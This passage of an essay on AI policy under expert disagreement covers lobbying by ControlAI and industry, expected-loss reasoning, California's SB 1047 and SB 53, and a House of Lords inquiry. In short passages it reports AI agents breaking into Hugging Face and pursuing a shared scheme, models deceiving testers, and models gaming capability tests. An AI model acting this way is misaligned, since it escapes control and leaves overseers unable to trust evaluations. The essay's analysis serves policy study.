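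A parliamentarian who signs may not believe that extinction is likely. The statement attributes that fear to other people, and a cautious member could sign because she wants a regulator. The 125 signatures also shouldn't be counted as separate judgments about the technical dispute, since most signatories couldn't assess it and many had seen that colleagues had signed.

Some legislators went on to propose or co-sponsor legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input. The amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs from three parties, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence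 as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the relevant human authorities.

A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Private members' bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. The second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. It also reports that the government had rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies.

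This is progress for the campaign, since no such bill existed in 2024. It also shows the limit of briefing backbenchers when ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law in the 2000s had the signatures of 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the House of Commons, and letters from about 200,000 people. It still took three and a half years and needed the government to adopt the idea.

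Congress may be harder still. By spring 2025 the Center for AI Policy had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with about six full-time staff on average. Three fairly senior members had accepted its edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power or financial independence. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. These edits were the strongest results Green-Lowe reported, even though he was then appealing for money, warning that the organisation would have to close within 30 days, and had good reason to describe its work favourably.

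ControlAI has worked in the United States since mid-2025. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices. ControlAI also reports on its US page that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures count activity and don't show how many legislators changed their views. In the United States, ControlAI asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which is a bolder request than its first one in Britain.

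Andrea Miotti of ControlAI says the group has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a ban of their own, but the briefings may not have prompted it, since Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in had just given every legislator a reason to think about AI. The proposals also differ. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that the Sanders and Casar proposal would also pause advanced AI development more generally, while ControlAI's draft would let other AI work continue.

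In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence, with witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. MPs and senators from several parties have since signed a statement asking Canada to negotiate an international ban with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Hearings are more substantial than signatures because they create a public record. Their value to a legislator who can't judge the technical dispute depends on whether the committee also called witnesses who disagreed with these groups.

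### The other visitors

Ministers hear much more from industry than from campaigners. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department had nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held with all non-industry groups combined.

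The comparison isn't entirely fair, as the evaluators admit, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers also have other reasons to meet AI firms, such as getting data centres built. American lobbying figures need similar care. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, but 126 of them were at Amazon, and many of those presumably worked on taxes, deliveries or cloud contracts. Even a tenth of the total would outnumber the staff of the Center for AI Policy.

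The companies do not all reassure policymakers, either. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for a slower pace, which Miotti thinks falls far short of what is needed. A policymaker may therefore hear from an industry lobbyist that AI is dangerous and from LeCun that the lobbyist is exaggerating.

Legislators have also heard from sceptical researchers, but at separate hearings. Bengio testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, and LeCun defended open-source AI before the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, so neither man could correct the other in front of the senators. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee that had taken evidence on language models concluded that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated. Less than two years later, peers were debating an international moratorium on superintelligence. Those who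 spoke in the later debate may have had better information, or may simply have met different advocates.

A committee can hear contrasting views in one sitting. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning about uncontrollable AI, alongside a business professor who described AI as central to almost everything he does. Hearing them together is better than holding separate sessions, but a professor who finds AI useful isn't necessarily an expert on whether people can control it. LeCun, or someone who shares his technical view, would have tested Yampolskiy's claims more directly.

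Other groups brief legislators on different concerns. In July 2026, Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain can't rely on continued access to the world's most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). An MP briefed by both these researchers and ControlAI has to worry that Britain will be denied powerful AI and also that someone will build it. The two fears are compatible, but they suggest different priorities for public money. The following month, Stanford University ran a three-day course on AI for Congress. In its booklet, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the university says that American leadership depends on sustained investment in academic research, a claim that serves its own interests.

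Legislators take in several of these messages at once. At the House roundtable in April 2026, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one firm's automated factories to *Star Trek*. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would do nothing for ten years until "the house is on fire", according to the account from the Office of Rep. Min. Frost didn't need another briefing on the danger, because his doubt was about whether Congress would act on it.

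### When the parties take sides

García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their parties. Members who had studied computer science or worked on environmental agreements asked different questions from those who hadn't. But she met only people who had accepted an invitation, and because the request for "binding regulation" didn't specify what the regulation would be, the parties could still disagree about it later.

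*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of American state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 129 who replied, 65% thought it better to regulate AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Similar majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties divided over the remedy, with 67% of Democrats wanting formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so these percentages are rough.

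Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as sources worth listening to. Democrats preferred academics more than Republicans did on AI policy in general, but both parties ranked academics about equally on specific ethical or security questions. An advocate who wants both parties to listen might therefore bring an independent researcher to discuss a particular problem and have the campaign's own staff explain the request.

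The researchers also followed several state bills. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Some legislators rejected that claim, so the sponsor, a Republican, argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". The legislature removed the requirement to prove the software free of bias and unanimously passed the rest. In Colorado, industry and civil rights groups fought over a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. The next year, six academics supported limits on facial recognition in Colorado, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the limits.

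Several things differed between the Colorado bills, so the academics may not be the reason the outcomes differed. In the Idaho compromise, people who cared mainly about racial bias lost the part of the bill that dealt with it. An advocate who presents loss of control as a matter of testing and transparency could likewise win votes from both parties for a law that does little about loss of control.

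This all happened before ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues think the chances for agreement have since narrowed as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections, partly to unseat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI development. Such spending can influence a legislator without changing what she believes about AI, because she can accept every argument in a briefing and still decide that she would lose the next election if she supported the bill.

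## Making policy while the experts disagree

A legislator who attends every briefing on AI may still not know whether LeCun or Bengio is right about control, but she has to vote anyway. A communicator can help by changing the question from who is right to what to do without knowing. Governments answer that kind of question when they decide how high to build a flood wall.

The new question isn't quite neutral. LeCun says the risk is close to zero, so a legislator who agrees that "we don't know" has already rejected the strict form of his view. She has good grounds for that, since nothing in his track record justifies near-certainty, but a communicator shouldn't present the question as neutral.

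### Multiplying the probability by the loss

The usual way to answer the new question is to compare expected losses. The argument has five premises:

1. There is some probability, p, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe if governments do nothing new.
2. The loss, L, would be enormous.
3. A proposed measure would remove some fraction, r, of that risk.
4. The measure would cost C, which includes whatever it delays or prevents as well as the money spent on it.
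5. A government should adopt the measure if the loss it can expect to avoid is larger than the cost, that is, if p × r × L > C.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, L, is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. That is far too low for extinction, but it avoids putting a price on everyone alive. Suppose also that an inspection regime costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected saving is p × $1 trillion, so the regime is worth having if p is above 1%. The expected saving is $100 billion for an expert who puts the risk at 10%, but $100 million, a hundredth of the cost, for one who puts it at 0.01%.

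People who make this argument usually focus on how likely and how terrible a catastrophe would be, and say little about whether their measure would prevent it. If the inspections don't work, r is zero and no loss is large enough to justify them. The 1% used here is invented, and nobody has a measured figure to replace it. A minister who knows no computer science can still ask an advocate what the inspectors would look for and what they could do if they found it.

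### Two ways to average 10% and 0.01%

If each of these figures came from a different adviser, the minister might take the plain average, which is about 5%. At 5%, the inspection regime is worth $50 billion, five times its cost.

She could also take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, or about 0.0001. The square root of their product is about 0.0033, which converts back to a probability of about 0.33%. At that probability, the regime is worth $3.3 billion and fails the test. Both methods are respectable and start from the same two opinions, but their answers differ fifteenfold and lead to opposite decisions.

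Each method also gives one side a reason to exaggerate. The table keeps the worried expert at 10% and lowers the sceptic's figure.

| Sceptic's estimate | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% | 0.033% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.0% | 0.0033% |

Lowering the sceptic's estimate barely changes the plain average, but each hundredfold reduction cuts the geometric mean of the odds tenfold. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever anyone else thinks. If the worried expert instead raises his estimate from 10% to 50%, the plain average rises fivefold, to 25%, and the geometric mean rises threefold, to 1%.

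The plain average makes sense if the minister believes that one of the two experts is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both are reading the same evidence with some error and the truth is probably in between. A technical advantage of the geometric mean is that if new evidence triples both experts' odds, the pooled odds triple too, which isn't true of the plain average.

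The dispute about control looks more like the first case. Guardrails either hold against a machine far more capable than its designers or they don't, and the truth is unlikely to be a compromise between LeCun and Bengio. That favours the plain average, though not with equal weights. If the minister thinks the worried expert has one chance in ten of being right, her average is about 1%, just enough to justify the inspections. A communicator might do better to ask her whether she would give the worried expert at least that chance. She can answer without arithmetic and see what she is being asked to assume.

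### Where the argument breaks down

If L includes everyone who might ever live, a probability of one in a trillion is enough to justify almost any measure. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the promised reward until, multiplied by its tiny probability, it is worth more than your wallet.

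Advocates reply that the probabilities in this dispute are nowhere near that small. Engineers take even 0.01% seriously. American nuclear regulators use one in 10,000 per year as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, and they expect operators to spend money to stay below it. But operators can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while the estimates for AI are personal judgments, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. It is sensible to distrust any argument that works only when the loss is astronomical, which is one reason for using $100 trillion here.

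Regulation can also cause disasters. Heavy rules could drive out small competitors and concentrate power, the outcome LeCun fears most. By the plain average, the inspection regime cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If it raised the probability of an equally bad concentration of power by the same amount, that would cancel the benefit, and nobody can estimate either figure that precisely. An advocate can reply that the danger depends on the measure. A duty to report accidents does little to entrench large firms, but a licence that takes two years to obtain could do a great deal.

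Attention is limited too. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that a generally intelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely risky, but argues that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to more urgent harms. It notes that 76% of 475 AI researchers in one survey thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. (Meta is a donor to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings.)

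But the case for waiting depends on a forecast. Brookings wrote that there was "still plenty of time" and "not a shred of evidence" that "glitchy" agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. After the Hugging Face break-in a year later, "glitchy" is no longer a good description of such agents, though the break-in wasn't research and so doesn't directly refute the claim. A policymaker who postpones a measure because the danger is remote should decide in advance what would change her mind.

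### Who has to prove what

In a court case, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Someone who thinks like Bengio would make developers show that a system is safe before they build or release it, while someone who thinks like LeCun would put the burden on whoever wants to restrict research. Because the evidence about whether AI systems can be controlled is inconclusive, the choice of who bears the burden will largely determine the policy.

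The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for assigning the burden of proof. The mild form, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify what to do. The strong form forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. The 2025 statement on superintelligence roughly follows the strong form, with scientific consensus as the required proof.

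The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle can't guide decisions because it forbids every option. Building advanced AI might kill people, but banning it might too, by delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives examples of regulating too strictly and too late. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles waving a red flag, which soon looked absurd. Seat belts were invented in 1885, but British drivers didn't have to wear them until 1983.

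Putting the burden of proof entirely on critics is also a problem, because a company can profit from doubt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco firms privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean that AI companies have the same motives, and some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about their products' risks than tobacco firms did. The comparison still explains why a regulator shouldn't have to prove harm using only what a company chooses to release.

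They also argue that evidence doesn't have to be harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. A sceptic can reply that physicists had a well-tested theory that predicted the explosion, but no such theory predicts that AI will escape control.

A legislator can divide the burden of proof. Developers know most about their own systems, so they should have to produce the evidence. People who want a restriction should have to justify it, with stronger reasons the more burdensome it is and the harder it is to undo. A company then couldn't refuse to disclose its safety tests on the grounds that nobody has proved any danger, and campaigners would need more than the lack of proof of safety to get a worldwide ban. Bengio could fairly answer that parliaments can repeal a ban but can't reverse an extinction. LeCun could reply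 that control of AI by one company or government might also be hard to reverse.

### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face in deciding when to act. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

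Bommasani and colleagues respond by recommending policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. The inspection example shows why such evidence can be worth paying for. Suppose the minister thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. If she adopts the $10 billion regime now, she gains $90 billion in the first case and loses $9.9 billion in the second, so she expects to gain about $40 billion. If she could find out which figure was right before deciding, she would avoid a 50% chance of losing $9.9 billion, so the information is worth up to about $5 billion to her.

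Evidence is worth that much only if it comes in time and settles the question. A government could learn a great deal about how agents break out of test environments from five years of incident reports, and LeCun and Bengio could still disagree as much as before. Gathering evidence also costs more than its supporters sometimes suggest. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that America's cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle compulsory reports of cyber incidents, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

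A developer or government can also respond to the dilemma by committing in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a set result on a capability test. Some companies have made such commitments voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

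People who disagree about the future can agree, for opposite reasons, on a trigger that brings in safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Someone who expects progress to stall thinks the trigger will never be reached, so it should impose almost no burden, while someone who expects rapid progress thinks it will soon bring in safeguards. But a government can measure a model's capabilities only after the developer has trained it, which is too late if the training itself was dangerous. A model that recognises the test may also give a misleading result. And a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive.

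### Five measures and two advisers

Disagreement about catastrophe matters much more for some measures than for others. The table lists what a supporter of each measure has to believe, and how advisers who think like LeCun or Bengio would probably respond. These responses are inferred from what the two men have said and signed.

| Measure | What a supporter has to believe | LeCun-like adviser | Bengio-like adviser |
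|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and test results | Outsiders know too little about these systems | Could accept, with exemptions for small firms and open research | Accepts as a first step |
| Incident reporting | Failures like those of 2026 could happen again | Could accept, since engineers learn from failures | Accepts |
| Outside audits | A company's own assurance isn't enough | Could accept for containment and products, but not as a condition for doing research | Accepts, and wants them before release |
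| Commitments triggered by measured capabilities | Dangerous capabilities may appear, and tests can detect them | Could accept if the threshold tracks real harm and open models can comply | Accepts, but doubts that tests catch everything |
| Ban on superintelligence | People could lose control of it, and may not learn how to prevent this in time | Rejects | Has signed a call for one |

A legislator can support disclosure and incident reporting without believing that humans could lose control of AI. The dispute matters a little more for audits, because a government that fears only ordinary accidents would inspect less than one that fears an AI escaping. Capability triggers can work without agreement about when or whether the capabilities will arrive, but the two advisers would disagree about where to set the threshold. The ban is the only one of these policies that requires the legislator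 to take Bengio's side.

A measure's details matter as much as its type. LeCun could welcome an audit of whether test environments are sealed, but an audit that every university must pass before publishing a model would threaten open research. A company that runs a model on its own computers can meet a requirement to be able to shut it down, but a company that has released the model for anyone to copy cannot.

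The measures that both advisers could accept would do the least if Bengio is right. Publishing a safety plan, for example, doesn't stop a machine that its makers can't control. A legislator who adopts only these measures has taken a position much closer to LeCun's, perhaps without meaning to. She can partly correct for this by treating disclosure and reporting as preparation for stronger rules, and by writing down what would lead her to adopt them.

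### California: a veto, a working group and a smaller law

No experiment seems to have tested whether legislators respond better to the question "what should we do?" than to "who is right?" California comes closest to such a test, because it asked both questions about the same subject within two years.

In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test for dangerous capabilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

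Eminent researchers disagreed about the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it involved no licences. Fortune (2024) listed LeCun, former Google Brain head Andrew Ng and Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the opponents, who thought the bill's wording too vague. Li also argued against it in the press, and Bengio (2024) replied in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that he had "enormous respect" for her work but considered the bill a light and measured first step.

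Legislators couldn't settle the matter by looking at institutions either. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, reported letters against it from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. The companies were divided internally. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff at leading firms had signed a statement supporting the bill, while OpenAI opposed it.

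The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which LeCun is unlikely to have made. With this objection, Newsom could reject the bill without choosing between the experts.

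That month he also asked the mathematician Jennifer Chayes, the political scientist and former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Li to lead an expert working group. Li was a prominent opponent of the bill, so her appointment might have produced a one-sided report. The group reduced that risk by having outsiders review its draft, including Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill, and Narayanan, who distrusts estimates of extinction risk. LeCun wasn't among the reviewers. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

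The California group's final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, briefly acknowledges the dispute: "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." It still recommends that companies disclose their safety practices, that California protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that developers report harmful incidents. On the extreme risks, it says only that if the people who fear them are right, inaction would have extremely serious consequences, and that the group is uncertain whether they are right. The report endorses no particular bill.

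The group also revised its text as the evidence changed. Between March and June it added findings that models sometimes deceive their testers and could soon give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Some commenters remained unconvinced, and a few doubted that the state had the expertise to oversee AI companies at all.

Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not make companies hire outside auditors, and it drops the shutdown requirement. The law contains the measures in the table that depend least on which experts are right.

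SB 53 also targets models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's objection that smaller models might be just as dangerous therefore applies to the law he signed as well as the bill he vetoed. Perhaps SB 53's lighter duties mattered more to him than which models it covered.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Other state laws that began at the same time address more immediate concerns, such as companion chatbots that talk to users about suicide and the data companies use for training. The summer's incidents exposed a weakness in SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident, which requires death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests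 designed to bring out that behaviour and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in qualified. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition to avoid a flood of useless reports, and reviewing it regularly, so this might be a good time to review it.

Some supporters of SB 1047 have looked for ways to add the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues signed an open letter about the merits of SB 813, a proposal for the state to approve independent bodies that would certify AI systems.

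California's experience suggests that changing the question put to policymakers can lead to a law, but the second bill also required less, and the companies had had another year to get used to the idea. There is little evidence so far on whether the law reduces catastrophic risk.

### The House of Lords: a dispute with a deadline

In July 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, began an inquiry into what large language models would do over the next three years. It heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist.

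At one session, a member asked for "a simple answer" on whether language models present a limited risk or an existential one, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which builds language models, told the committee that he did "not see a strong existential risk" from them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that language models weren't on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, and that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

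The two answers conflict less than a headline would suggest. Both men thought that language models alone were unlikely to end humanity. They disagreed about what else researchers might soon add to those models, and LeCun and Bengio have a similar disagreement.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee dealt with this by separating the risks by size and date. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 British deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged that one was unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It said an existential disaster was almost certain not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten. It called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. In its online summary, the committee told the public that a "robot apocalypse is not likely" (the UK Parliament's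 *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*).

Setting a time limit was sensible, because a government can plan for three years without settling what happens in thirty. The ten-year judgment is harder to defend. Russell had declined to rule out a breakthrough within 20 years, and some surveys the committee cited gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. "Highly likely" is also weaker than it sounds, since it means 80–90% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. If the committee meant the phrase that way, it was leaving a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade, and concern about that would not be exaggerated. It probably meant a much smaller risk, since it also wrote of a "remote chance", but a minister who read only the summary wouldn't have known that the size of the risk was in question.

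The committee was more careful about catastrophes short of extinction. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that the worst risks, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this a blind spot and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what signs would precede it. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve".

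The committee took the fear of concentrated power just as seriously. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The committee recommended that officials have outsiders systematically challenge their policies, and that the government make competition an explicit aim. An adviser who thinks like LeCun and one who thinks like Bengio could each have supported much of the report.

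The House of Lords committee's recommendations had less effect than California's. The government replied in May 2024 and lost a general election two months later. Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, and the inquiry closed the same day (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023). In that debate Lord Strasburger praised the report but said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). The new government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and parliamentarians were still asking for them in 2026.

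Even good advice may do little unless someone with the power to act is waiting for it. Newsom had asked for his report, and Wiener had a bill ready that could include its ideas, whereas a select committee can only recommend.

The committee's forecast that no existential disaster would happen within three years runs until February 2027 and looks likely to hold, but the evidence behind its ten-year judgment has already weakened. That evidence included Russell's reassurance that language models couldn't carry out long-term plans, yet by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents were pursuing a shared scheme for days. Someone needs to revisit a time-limited finding when it expires, or sooner if the facts behind it change, and the committee didn't arrange for that.
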